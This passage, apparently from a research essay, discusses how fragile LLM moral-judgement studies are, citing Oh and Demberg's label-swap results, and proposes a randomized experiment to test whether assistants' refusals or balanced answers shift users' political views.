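Some studies of models' moral views have mistaken answering habits for values. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) rechecked a study by Takemoto, who had asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. When Oh and Demberg changed only the option labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the preferences of one small model, Llama 2, almost entirely reversed.

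They also found a flaw in how Takemoto generated the dilemmas. When the choice was between swerving and driving straight, each option always had the same label, so a model that tended to pick one label would have appeared biased for or against intervening. OMIT always pairs "no" with inaction, which carries a similar risk.

Oh and Demberg then wrote each dilemma in 16 versions, with differences that shouldn't affect the answer, such as punctuation or the order of the options. The most consistent of the four models they tested this way, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.6 percent of cases. That standard is harsh, since a single changed answer counts as a failure, and the model was much more consistent about sparing people over pets than about choosing between the young and the old. All four models are now old, but the results still show that one phrasing of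 a question isn't enough to establish a model's moral outlook.

This problem affects Timoneda's audit less because the systems answered in their own words and the main comparison is between users who asked the same question. The users' earlier messages had to differ, though, so some of the apparent response to their politics may be a response to their tone.

### What users believe afterwards

These experiments measured what AI systems write or how people rate it, not whether it changes people's opinions. Timoneda used scripts in place of users, so no real person's opinion could change. Cheung and colleagues compared the judgments of models and people, but did not test whether the models' advice changed anyone's support for a law. Hall and Stray asked thousands of Americans how slanted neutral answers seemed or how much they approved of them.

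There is good evidence that AI systems can change people's views by arguing. Timoneda cites experiments in which conversations with AI changed people's preferences between candidates, and another in which they reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent. A system that doesn't argue may also affect people. The student who asks about abolishing the monarchy might take a refusal as a sign that the subject is dangerous, or she might be annoyed and read about republics instead.

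To test the direction claim for assistants, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different answers. One group would receive a refusal, another a balanced survey, a third the survey that treats the monarchy as the default, and a fourth a verdict. A fifth would have no conversation, so that researchers could tell whether the refusal had changed anything. They would ask everyone about the monarchy before and after, and again some weeks later. They should also test whether people know how the country could lawfully change its constitution. They would have to repeat the experiment in a republic, with the question reversed, to distinguish support for monarchy from support for the status quo.

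The effects may be too small for an ordinary study to detect. In the earlier example, replacing a refusal with a balanced survey gained the republicans a net 10,000 supporters among a million users, a shift of one percentage point. By the usual statistical standards, a simple comparison of two groups would need nearly 38,000 people in each to reliably detect a difference that small. Asking the same people before and after would require fewer people, but a study of a few hundred volunteers could easily miss an effect that would change thousands of minds among a real assistant's users.
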